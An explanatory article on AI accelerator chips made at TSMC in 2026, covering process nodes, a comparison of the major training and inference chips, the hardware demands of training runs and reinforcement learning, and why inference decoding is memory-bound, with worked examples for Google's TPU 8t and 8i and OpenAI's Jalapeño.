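# Training chips, inference chips and AI's dependence on TSMC

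## What are AI chips, and who makes them?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running one mostly means multiplying big grids of these numbers by other grids. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small multiplying units can do them in parallel and finish long before a general-purpose processor with a few dozen fast cores. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which first sold them for video game graphics. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI now design accelerators too.

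None of these companies owns a factory that could make such a chip. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. For advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing, estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips.

### Training and inference

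Training adjusts a model's parameters using data. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The software measures the error in these predictions, works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts every parameter slightly. It repeats this with new batches of text, often for weeks or months. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A large run would take too long on a single chip, so developers spread the work over many thousands. Google can connect more than 134,000 of its latest training chips in one network, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

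Inference, also called serving, is running a finished model to produce outputs. The model reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time, and its parameters stay fixed throughout. Unlike a training run, inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. The two overlap in reinforcement learning, where the model has to produce attempts through inference before they can be scored. A chip sold for inference may therefore also be used to help train a model.

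### Merchant and custom chips

Merchant chips are accelerators that any buyer can order, such as the GPUs sold by Nvidia and its American rival AMD. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Nvidia held roughly 70% of the AI chip market in the spring of 2026.

A custom accelerator is a chip that a company designs or commissions for its own workloads. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the oldest of the big programmes. Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia, Meta has MTIA, and OpenAI has Jalapeño, which it unveiled in June 2026. Trade writers often call these chips ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits).

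A custom chip is designed around one company's needs, but other companies may use it too. By October 2025, Amazon had around 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Google has long rented TPUs to its cloud customers, and with the seventh generation, Ironwood, it began selling them as well. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts Anthropic's direct purchases at 400,000 or more, on top of about 600,000 that it rents. A TPU that customers can buy is close to a merchant chip, but it still counts as custom because Google designs it primarily around its own models. OpenAI's Jalapeño is a purer case. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes it as captive silicon, meaning that OpenAI builds it for its own use.

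### From design to data centre

Jalapeño is a useful example of how a chip is produced because so many firms work on it. OpenAI's engineers chose the architecture, which covers how many multiplying units and how much memory the chip would have, and how data would move between them. Broadcom, an American chip company, then turned a logical description of the chip into an exact arrangement of transistors and wires, a step OpenAI (2026) calls the silicon implementation. Broadcom also supplied the networking.

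Most companies with custom chips hire a partner for this stage, though how they divide the work varies. For its eighth-generation TPUs, Google is working with Broadcom on the training chip and, by most accounts, with the Taiwanese firm MediaTek on the inference chip. Nvidia does the equivalent work in-house.

The design stage ends with the tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the foundry. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates Jalapeño's tape-out to November 2025. OpenAI advertises nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team in mid-2024. Both figures can be right because they count from different starting points.

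TSMC then prints many copies of the design, called dies, onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. Some dies are faulty, and the share that work is called the yield. Jalapeño has one main compute die, roughly as large as a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, and a separate input/output die that carries data on and off the package. The first dies went to OpenAI's laboratory for testing. By August 2026 a revised version was in the factory, and Shan and colleagues put its gain in performance per watt at roughly 25%.

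An accelerator needs a lot of data close to its compute die. That data is held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of eight or twelve memory chips that sit right beside the die. TSMC does not make HBM, which comes from three companies: Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Samsung is the likely supplier for Jalapeño, though neither company appears to have confirmed it.

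Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM stacks. TSMC's version, CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), mounts them on one base with very dense wiring between them. The finished package is what people usually mean by "an AI chip", although it contains silicon from at least two manufacturers.

The last step is assembly. The Canadian company Celestica contributes the boards and racks for Jalapeño. An Ironwood rack at Google holds 16 trays of four TPUs each, according to SemiAnalysis, and Google can wire 144 such racks into one system. Jalapeño systems go up to 2,048 chips, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). OpenAI planned its first deployment, which will be small, for the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to build up gradually over 2027, with most of the output towards the end of that year, more than three years after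 design work began.

Making an accelerator takes months, even when the chip is already in full production. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The HBM has to be on hand by the time packaging starts. An accelerator that ships at the end of December 2026 would contain dies made in early September and packaged around the start of November. These figures are rough, and Epoch AI treats them as ranges. The lag matters for anyone counting chips, because some of the wafers for a calendar year's accelerators are made the year before. In Epoch AI's model, the wafers for 2025 accelerators were made from September 2024 to August 2025.

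### What "3nm" means

Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a process node. The industry names nodes after lengths, such as 7nm, 5nm, 3nm and 2nm, where nm stands for nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre. TSMC calls its recent nodes N5, N3 and N2. The lengths once roughly matched the size of a feature on the transistor, but they stopped doing so decades ago. On an N3 chip, the transistor gates repeat at intervals of more than 40 nanometres, and the finest wires at more than 20. The number is now only a label for a generation, so it can't be used to compare one company's "3nm" node with another's.

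Even within TSMC, process names don't reliably identify generations. Nvidia's current Blackwell GPUs use a process called 4NP, which is a refined member of the 5nm family despite its name. N3 covers several variants. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, reports that the first, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered. Customers adopted N3 more widely with N3E, a relaxed version that needs far fewer passes through the most expensive lithography machines. Several of the newest accelerators use N3P, a later refinement.

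The main benefits of a newer node are that it fits more transistors into the same area and lowers the energy each one needs to switch. Designers can use these gains to add multiplying units, raise speed or cut power use. Accelerator designers want all three, because their biggest dies are already at the size limit of the lithography machines and their customers are short of power as well as chips. A newer logic node does little for the HBM, which other factories make on other processes.

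### The main chips in late 2026

The table below covers the accelerators that do most of the computing at the leading AI companies, or soon will. The nodes for Nvidia, AMD and Amazon come from Chiam and colleagues, and those for Jalapeño come from Shan and colleagues. The nodes for Microsoft and Meta come from Tom's Hardware, which doesn't specify the 3nm variant for either company and says only that Meta's is "reportedly" 3nm.

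| Chip | Designer | Process (all TSMC) | Memory | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackwell | Nvidia | 4NP (5nm family) | 192 GB HBM3E; 288 GB in Blackwell Ultra | Training and inference |
| Rubin | Nvidia | N3P | 288 GB HBM4 | Training and inference |
| MI355X | AMD | N3 compute dies | 288 GB HBM3E | Training and inference |
| MI455X | AMD | N2 compute dies, N3 for other tiles | 432 GB HBM4 | Training and inference |
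| TPU 8t | Google | N3 family | 216 GB HBM3E | Large-scale pre-training |
| TPU 8i | Google | N3 family | 288 GB HBM3E | Sampling, serving and reasoning |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | N3P | 144 GB HBM3E | Training and inference |
| Maia 200 | Microsoft | 3nm | 216 GB HBM3E | Inference |
| MTIA 400 | Meta | 3nm (reportedly) | 288 GB HBM | Inference |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI | N3P compute die, N3E input/output die | 216 GB HBM4 | Inference |

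HBM3E and HBM4 are successive generations of high-bandwidth memory. In Google's description of the TPU 8i, "sampling" means having a model generate outputs, including its attempts during reinforcement learning.

Published accounts disagree about the manufacturing process for Google's TPU 8 chips. Google gives the chips' memory and speed in detail but has not named the process. In April 2026, heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) reported that TSMC was "apparently" making at least the compute dies on 2nm, and The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) also gave 2nm, with a target of late 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* instead places both chips on the N3 (3nm) family, as Chiam and colleagues had a month earlier, and TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relayed a report of mass production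 on 3nm from the third quarter of 2026.

The dates support N3. Google promised the chips to cloud customers within 2026, and by November it was adding variants. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) counts four new TPU systems in a single year. A late-2027 target does not fit those dates, so The Next Web's source may have meant the following generation. N3 is much better supported, though only Google or a laboratory that cuts a chip open can settle the question.

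For most of the recent AI boom, developers trained on chips with the most advanced designs, but those chips weren't made on the most advanced manufacturing process. TSMC began shipping chips made on its N3 process for revenue in 2023, mostly for phones and personal computers, and Apple's iPhone processors have used it since the A17 of that year. AI accelerators followed about two years later, with Google's Ironwood and AMD's MI350 series in 2025. Nvidia waited for Rubin, whose systems were only starting to reach customers in August 2026, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins even this year. Phones go first partly because their processors are small. A single flaw in the wafer can ruin a whole die, and an accelerator die is several times larger than a phone processor, so big accelerators are a poor fit for a new process that still produces many flaws.

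The gap has closed. AMD's MI455X has compute dies on N2, the newest node in volume production, and every other new design in the table is on N3.

None of the new inference chips uses an older, cheaper process, even though they only run finished models. Jalapeño's compute die is made on the same node as Rubin's and is similar in size. At the low precision that both companies quote, it reaches 13.4 quadrillion operations per second, compared with 17.5 quadrillion for one Rubin compute die, and its power rating is 700 watts, compared with 900 or more. OpenAI gave up some peak speed for efficiency.

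Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, differs from its inference chip, the 8i, in the same way. They share a process family and a memory generation, but the 8t can do about a quarter more operations per second, while the 8i has a third more HBM. The 8i package has eight memory stacks and the 8t has six. At the August conference, Google showed the two side by side without labels and asked the audience to pick out the inference chip. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that most people got it right.

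## What does training a frontier model demand of hardware?

Google gave the TPU 8t more arithmetic capacity and less memory than the 8i to suit pre-training. In pre-training, the cluster repeats one calculation, the training step, many thousands of times. Each step loads the arithmetic units, the memory and the network at different moments, and the cluster must finish one step before starting the next.

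### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of text, often millions of tokens, which the software divides among the chips. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in the text. Every layer multiplies a grid of numbers representing the text by a grid of parameters, then passes the result to the next layer. Most of the load is arithmetic, but memory also fills up because the backward pass needs the intermediate results from every layer. The chips have to store these results or calculate them again.

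The backward pass goes from the last layer to the first and calculates a gradient for each parameter, which measures how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications, one to calculate its own gradients and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. The forward pass needs only one per layer, so the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic.

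Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses this rule to estimate compute, as do Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh multiply 6 by 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

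After the backward pass, each chip has gradients only for its own share of the batch. The chips have to add these gradients up so that they all make the same update to the model's weights, an operation called an all-reduce. It involves little arithmetic but a lot of network traffic.

A common way to add up the gradients is to arrange the chips in a ring. With eight chips, each one cuts its list of gradients into eight pieces and sends one to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that piece and passes the sum on. After seven rounds, each chip holds one fully summed piece, and seven more rounds carry these pieces to every chip. Each chip sends data to only one neighbour, and the total it sends is less than twice the size of its gradient list, however many chips are in the ring.

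Finally, the software adjusts each parameter using its gradient and, usually, a running average of earlier gradients. This takes few operations per parameter, but the chips have to read and rewrite every parameter and every average, so the update demands more of memory than of arithmetic. Chips can do much of the multiplication in training with 4-bit numbers, but the software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters for the update, according to the trade publication StorageReview in *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. A single correction can be so small that a 4-bit number would round it away. For a model with a trillion parameters, the master copy takes 4 terabytes and a 32-bit running average takes another 4. Together they would fill the memory of about 37 TPU 8t chips.

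Some update rules, such as Muon, put more work on the arithmetic units and the network. Muon works on whole grids of parameters, which are split across chips, so the chips have to gather the pieces, do the calculation and send the results back. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, uses Muon and reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it overlaps these transfers with other work and finishes the update of a trillion-parameter model in 0.2 seconds.

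All of this depends on the chips staying in step, because each update needs gradients from every chip and the next forward pass needs the updated parameters. Developers could let each chip go at its own pace, but some gradients would then be computed from parameters that other chips had since updated, which makes training less reliable. Google kept its chips in step even when it trained Gemini 2.5 in more than one data centre at once, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026).

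The slowest chip therefore sets the pace. If a step normally takes two seconds and one chip out of 50,000 takes three, the other 49,999 sit idle for a second. Delays may also come from the hosts, the ordinary processors that prepare the data and coordinate the work. StorageReview notes that small host delays add up to a measurable loss in a pod of 9,600 chips.

### Splitting a model across chips

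Developers have several ways to divide the work, and each produces a different kind of network traffic.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups only need to combine their gradients once per step. The method is simple and works well over long distances, but it doesn't help fit a model that is too big for one chip.

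Tensor parallelism divides individual multiplications among chips. Four chips might each hold a quarter of a parameter grid and calculate a quarter of the result. They must then exchange these partial results before the model can continue. The exchanges occur in every layer, in both passes, so a model with a hundred layers needs hundreds of them per step. If the links between chips are slow, the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

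Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of chips. One group might hold layers 1 to 20 and the next layers 21 to 40, with only the output of layer 20 travelling between them, which is far less traffic than in tensor parallelism. But the later groups are idle until the earlier ones finish. Developers reduce this idle time by splitting the batch into small pieces and feeding them in one after another, so later groups can start before earlier ones finish the whole batch. Some chips are still idle at the start and end of each batch.

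Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by putting different experts on different chips. Experts are alternative blocks of parameters within a layer. Each layer has many, and a small router picks a few for each token. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for any one token. Each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back, so any chip may need to send data to any other. The amounts change from step to step because they depend on the text.

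Large runs combine several of these methods. For Composer 2.5, Cursor spread the expert parameters over many GPUs, since they make up most of the model, and often kept the rest within a single server or rack.

Chips that share a layer have to exchange data constantly, so they need to be in the same pod, a group of chips with very fast direct links. Groups of chips that only combine gradients exchange less data, so they can be in different pods or even different cities. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, using data parallelism across the pods.

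### Google's TPU 8t

The TPU 8t, for example, suits this traffic. Google connects 9,600 of them in what it calls a superpod. Together they have about 2 petabytes of HBM and can perform 121 quintillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers.

The chips form a 3D torus, a grid in which each chip links directly to six neighbours and the links at each edge wrap round to the opposite side. Every row is therefore a ring, which is what the all-reduce needs. StorageReview describes the usual arrangement as data parallelism along one axis, tensor parallelism along another and pipeline parallelism along the third.

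A torus is much worse when distant chips need to exchange data. Gupta and Mugazambi give the example of a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, where the longest journey takes 16 hops (4 + 4 + 8). This slows expert routing but not ring traffic, which only goes to the next chip. Google partly makes up for it with SparseCores, small on-chip processors that sort tokens by expert. It originally built them to look up entries in the huge tables of recommendation systems. Google also doubled the speed of the links over the previous generation, to 19.2 terabits a second per chip.

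Links between pods are much slower than links within them. Google's new Virgo network carries up to 47 petabits a second between the two halves of a 134,000-chip cluster, or about 0.35 terabits a second per chip if spread evenly. Companies count bandwidth differently, but by any of their methods a chip can move data at least ten times faster inside its superpod than outside it. Google says its software can train on more than a million TPUs as a single cluster, although StorageReview notes that current deployments haven't reached that size.

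The TPU 8t also has a balance of arithmetic and memory typical of a training chip. Each chip has 216 GB of HBM, which it reads at 6,528 GB a second, and can perform 12.6 quadrillion operations a second (12.6 petaFLOPS) at 4-bit precision. A 4-bit number takes up half a byte, so the chip can read about 13 trillion of them a second and do nearly 1,000 operations in the time it takes to read one. Each parameter needs two operations per token, so to stay fully busy the chip must use each parameter it reads for nearly 500 tokens. That is easy in pre-training, where a chip processes thousands of tokens together, but much harder when a model is writing an answer one token at a time.

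Jouppi and colleagues report that the peak speed of Google's training chips rose about a hundredfold from 2017 to 2025, while their memory speed rose about tenfold. The TPU 8t's memory is slower than that of the previous generation, Ironwood, which reads 7,300 GB a second.

Much of the jump in arithmetic speed comes from using lower precision, though. Ironwood's peak of 4.6 petaFLOPS is at 8-bit precision, the lowest Google quotes for it. Halving the number of bits doubles the TPU 8t's speed, so its 8-bit peak should be about 6.3 petaFLOPS, roughly 37% higher than Ironwood's. The rest of the gain is available only for calculations that still work with 4-bit numbers, and not all calculations do, according to ServeTheHome's report on Google's August talk.

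### Keeping the cluster productive

Reliability matters as much as speed because one missing chip can stop a training step. Engineers measure reliability with goodput, the share of a cluster's normal training speed that results in lasting progress. In an example from Jouppi and colleagues, a system that spends 10% of its time recovering from failures has a goodput of 90%.

The usual protection against failures is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and everything else needed to resume. When a chip fails, the cluster returns to its last checkpoint and repeats the lost work. If a failure occurs every three hours, the software saves a checkpoint every half hour and restarting takes five minutes, the average failure wastes 20 minutes (15 of repeated work and five of restarting), which puts goodput at about 89%. With a checkpoint every ten minutes and a two-minute restart, goodput rises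 to about 96%. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the time spent saving, which can matter because StorageReview puts the largest checkpoints at hundreds of terabytes. At the 10 terabytes a second that Google advertises for the TPU 8t's storage system, 300 terabytes takes about 30 seconds to save.

Google's other main tool is replacing faulty hardware. It builds its training pods from cubes of 64 chips, with fixed wiring inside each cube and optical switches between cubes. The switches steer light with tiny mirrors, so software can disconnect a faulty cube and connect a spare without anyone moving cables. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) describes this design for every generation from TPU v4 to the 8t. A superpod of 9,600 chips would have 150 cubes.

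Without the switches, a pod this large would rarely work as a whole. An Ironwood pod has 2,304 hosts, each controlling four chips. If every host were available 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, all 2,304 would be working at once only about 10% of the time. Google can instead run four jobs of 2,048 chips on an Ironwood pod and keep 16 cubes as spares.

Some faults are harder to detect because the chip keeps running but gives wrong answers. Once the chips combine their gradients, one bad result affects every copy of the model. Ironwood has circuits that test its arithmetic units, and others that repeat a random sample of calculations in idle moments and compare the results. Jouppi and colleagues report that the repeated calculations have found defective chips that every other test missed. The TPU 8t adds tests that run during idle cycles.

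Google's design target for the TPU 8t is a goodput of over 97%, according to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Measured goodput was 93% for Gemini 2.5 and 97% for Gemini 1.0, which was trained on a smaller system. Matching the Gemini 1.0 figure on a much larger cluster would be an improvement, because a larger cluster has more parts that can fail.

### How many chips a run needs

To show how these factors combine, this example assumes a run of 10²⁷ operations that lasts 90 days, on chips that each sustain 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and draw 2 kW, including their share of the power for hosts, networking and cooling.

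Dividing 10²⁷ by 2 × 10¹⁵ gives 5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for a single chip. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs about 64,300 chips, which draw about 129 MW at 2 kW each. These figures assume no time is lost to failures. The table shows the effect of lower goodput if the developer either adds chips to finish on time or keeps the original 64,300 and finishes late.

| Goodput | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Days with 64,300 chips |
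| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 64,300 | 129 MW | 90 |
| 97% (Google's target) | 66,300 | 133 MW | 93 |
| 93% (Gemini 2.5) | 69,100 | 138 MW | 97 |
| 85% | 75,600 | 151 MW | 106 |

At 85% rather than 97%, the run would need about 9,300 more chips, nearly a whole superpod. Even with perfect reliability, it would need seven TPU 8t superpods, so it would depend on the slower links between pods as well as the fast ones inside them.

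The sustained speed is the most uncertain input. Chips never reach their peak speed across a whole run because they have to wait for memory and the network. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pre-training reaches 15% to 35% of peak, which is normally measured at 16-bit precision. For a TPU 8t, 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second is 16% of the 4-bit peak and about 32% of the likely 8-bit peak. If the peak halves again at 16 bits, as it does on Ironwood, the same speed is about 63% of it. Assuming 2 × 10¹⁵ is therefore reasonable for a run that mostly uses 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, but too optimistic for one that relies on 16-bit numbers.

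The example is also larger than most recent runs appear to be. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter there, argues that the largest Claude models could still have used more. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs only about 6,430 chips for 90 days, or two-thirds of one superpod. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for pre-training, but this includes slower chips.

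Electricity use has grown far more slowly than the number of operations. The example run would use about 278 gigawatt-hours, some 216 times the 1.3 gigawatt-hours that Patel and Singh cite as an estimate for training OpenAI's GPT-3, but it would perform roughly 3,200 times as many operations.

The 64,300 chips cover only the final run. Developers also use chips for experiments and abandoned runs, and Epoch AI finds that final runs make up a minority of spending on research and development compute.

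### How reinforcement learning changes the picture

The calculation so far treats the whole run as pre-training. The model learns to do things like write code and solve science problems during reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own scored attempts, called rollouts.

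Generating rollouts is inference, so it depends most on memory speed and leaves many of the arithmetic units idle. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* counts eight operations per parameter for each rollout token, compared with six in pre-training. The extra two are for generating the token. On that count, generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic, but it can easily take most of the time. If the chips reached 25% of their peak speed while training on the rollouts and 5% while generating them, generation would take more than 60% of the chip time. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning as a whole runs at 5% to 20% of peak.

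Rollouts can also be very long, with Cursor's running to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one kind of task, Cursor deletes a feature from a working program, has the model rebuild it, and runs the program's tests to score the result. Those tests run on ordinary processors. Other developers score outputs with a language model, which needs its own accelerators. Thomson's developers set aside 32 Nvidia GPUs to judge outputs throughout each stage of reinforcement learning, according to *Thomson* (2026).

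Generating rollouts demands less of the network. Rollouts don't depend on one another, so the chips generating them don't have to stay in step, and a failure loses a few rollouts without stopping the rest of the cluster. The chips do need the updated parameters after each update, or at least every few updates. Developers can therefore generate rollouts on a separate group of chips, even of a different type, such as Google's TPU 8i.

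Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of a frontier model's compute goes to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to divide a given compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, reinforcement learning's best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because it adds little until pre-training has made the model stronger. The study's models are tiny by commercial standards, though, and some of the larger ones gained almost nothing from extra reinforcement learning.

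Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports a graphic from Cursor that puts about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute into Cursor's own additional training, including further pre-training as well as reinforcement learning. Cursor started from another developer's finished model, so a laboratory that trains from scratch would probably have a lower share.

Post-training's share has grown at the largest laboratories, however. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress, from o1 to the GPT-5 series, to post-training on a single base model, GPT-4o. Pre-training still matters. SemiAnalysis expected OpenAI to return to it, and Cursor announced in May 2026 that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute.

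A larger share of reinforcement learning raises the number of chips needed in the worked example, because chips sustain a lower speed during it than during pre-training. If reinforcement learning accounts for 30% of the 10²⁷ operations and runs at half the speed of pre-training, the run would need about 83,600 chips instead of 64,300, and about 167 MW instead of 129 MW, not counting time lost to failures. The half-speed assumption is the ratio between the midpoints of Epoch AI's two ranges.

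## What does running a model demand, and why does it suit custom chips?

Chips run far below peak speed when they generate rollouts because rollouts are inference, which loads the hardware unevenly. The model first reads the prompt (prefill) and then writes its answer (decode).

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass. Each layer multiplies them all by its parameters at once, as in the forward pass of training, and the pass produces the first token of the answer. In decode, the model generates each further token in a separate pass. It can't start on a token until it has the previous one, because each token it writes becomes part of its input.

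The phases share a store of intermediate results called the KV cache. Language models contain attention layers, which let each token draw on the tokens before it. For every token, an attention layer calculates a key and a value, both short lists of numbers. The layer compares each new token with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and the closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes in. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the answer grows, so the software calculates them once and keeps them. Prefill builds the cache, and each decode step reads all of it and adds one token's entries.

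Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, it would process about 5.1 million tokens instead of 10,500.

Arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefill, while memory and network delay limit decode, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, a January 2026 paper by Ma and Patterson of Google. At the time, they knew of no GPU or TPU built solely for language-model inference. Chip companies had mostly sold cut-down versions of their training systems for the job.

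### A worked example

Google's TPU 8i reads its HBM at 8,601 GB a second and peaks at 10.1 petaFLOPS on 4-bit numbers. Suppose one chip serves a dense model, one that uses every parameter for every token, with 70 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 35 GB.

The chip has to read all 35 GB for each decode step, because its on-chip memory is far too small to hold them between steps. Reading them takes about 4.1 milliseconds, so the chip can't run more than about 246 steps a second. *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook on running models on TPUs, recommends the same calculation as a quick lower limit on decode time. Each token requires two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, which the chip could finish in 14 microseconds. Decoding for a single user therefore uses about 0.3% of the chip's peak arithmetic capacity.

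During prefill, the same chip needs much more time for computation than for reading parameters. A 10,000-token prompt needs 1.4 quadrillion operations, which take about 0.14 seconds at peak speed. Reading the parameters still takes only 4 milliseconds, because all the tokens go through each layer together.

Operators raise the chip's utilisation during decode by batching, which means serving many users at once. At each step, the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to generate one token for each user in the batch. If it had to read only the parameters, a batch of about 294 users would keep its arithmetic units fully busy.

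But each user has a separate KV cache, and the chip has to read that too. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates its size for Llama 3 70B, a dense model with 80 layers. Each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, with 128 numbers in each, so the cache holds 163,840 numbers per token. At 8 bits a number, an 8,000-token conversation takes up about 1.3 GB. The table applies that size to the TPU 8i example.

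| Users in the batch | KV caches | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip | Share of peak arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 GB | 4.2 ms | 237 | 237 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 10.5 GB | 5.3 ms | 189 | 1,510 | 2.1% |
| 32 | 41.9 GB | 8.9 ms | 112 | 3,580 | 5.0% |
| 128 | 167.8 GB | 23.6 ms | 42 | 5,430 | 7.5% |
| 190 | 249.0 GB | 33.0 ms | 30 | 5,750 | 8.0% |

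Going from 8 users to 128 gives about 3.6 times as many tokens from the same chip, but each user's answer arrives at less than a quarter of the speed. At 190 users the HBM is nearly full. Even with unlimited HBM capacity, decode would use at most about 9% of the chip's peak arithmetic, because the chip would spend nearly all its time reading caches. These limits are optimistic because they ignore network delay and assume the memory always runs at full speed.

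A smaller cache raises the ceiling, and storing it at 4 bits instead of 8 would roughly double that ceiling. Model designers have also shrunk the cache by changing attention itself. The Llama models share each key and value among several parts of a layer, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, compresses them. Patel and Singh estimate that DeepSeek's method shrinks the cache about tenfold compared with the original design. They treat these changes as hardware decisions, made to save memory bandwidth.

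Speculative decoding also puts idle arithmetic units to work. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those that match its own output and discarding the rest. Checking five tokens takes hardly longer than generating one, because the chip reads the parameters once either way. Shan and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five.

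Measurements on real systems show that answering each user faster greatly reduces how much a system can process per unit of power. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) includes results for Nvidia's Blackwell systems on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis in which each request has a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. Running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, a Blackwell system processed up to 44,960 tokens a second per kilowatt, counting prompts and answers. At its fastest speed for a single user, 535 tokens a second, it processed 427 tokens a second per kilowatt, about a hundredth as many. The drop was almost the same for the two larger models in the test.

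Large batches also make users wait longer for an answer to begin. Ibarra and colleagues found that Google's Ironwood took 5.41 seconds on average to produce the first token with 256 requests in progress at once.

### Why network delay matters

A single chip can't hold the largest models. Kimi K2.5 takes up about 520 GB at 4 bits, which would nearly fill the memory of two TPU 8i chips even without any caches. Splitting a model also speeds up decode, because eight chips that each hold an eighth of the parameters can read them in an eighth of the time.

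The chips then have to exchange partial results in every layer. In decode these messages are small, since each carries data for only one token per user, so the delay before a message arrives matters more than the link's data rate. Google's engineers found a case of this in the software that runs open models on TPUs, which made two small exchanges per expert layer. Merging them into one saved about 80 microseconds per layer, or about 4.6 milliseconds per pass over DeepSeek-V3's 58 such layers, according to Ibarra and colleagues. In the example above, the chip reads the whole 70-billion-parameter model in less time than that.

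Mixture-of-experts models also make batching less effective. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so as the batch grows, the chips have to read more of the model's parameters.

### How TPU 8i and Jalapeño respond

The TPU 8i has 384 MB of on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood, and Gupta and Mugazambi say it can hold a larger KV cache without using HBM. This memory is SRAM, which sits on the logic die and is much faster than HBM but takes up a lot of space there. In the 70-billion-parameter example, 384 MB would hold only about 2,300 tokens of cache, so the on-chip memory helps most when a model's cache is compressed or many chips share it.

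Google also replaced the 3D torus of its training chips with a network called Boardfly. Four chips form a tray, eight trays form a group in which every tray connects to every other, and optical switches join up to 36 groups into a pod of 1,152 chips. In a pod with 1,024 active chips, no message needs more than seven hops, compared with 16 in a torus of that size. A separate unit on each chip combines results from the chip's cores, which Google says makes that step five times faster. Google claims that latency improves by up to 50% for communication-heavy workloads.

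The time each hop takes can matter as much to the delay as the number of hops. Ibarra and colleagues say that in their forthcoming measurements, Ironwood's torus often beats Nvidia's single-hop switches on small messages between experts.

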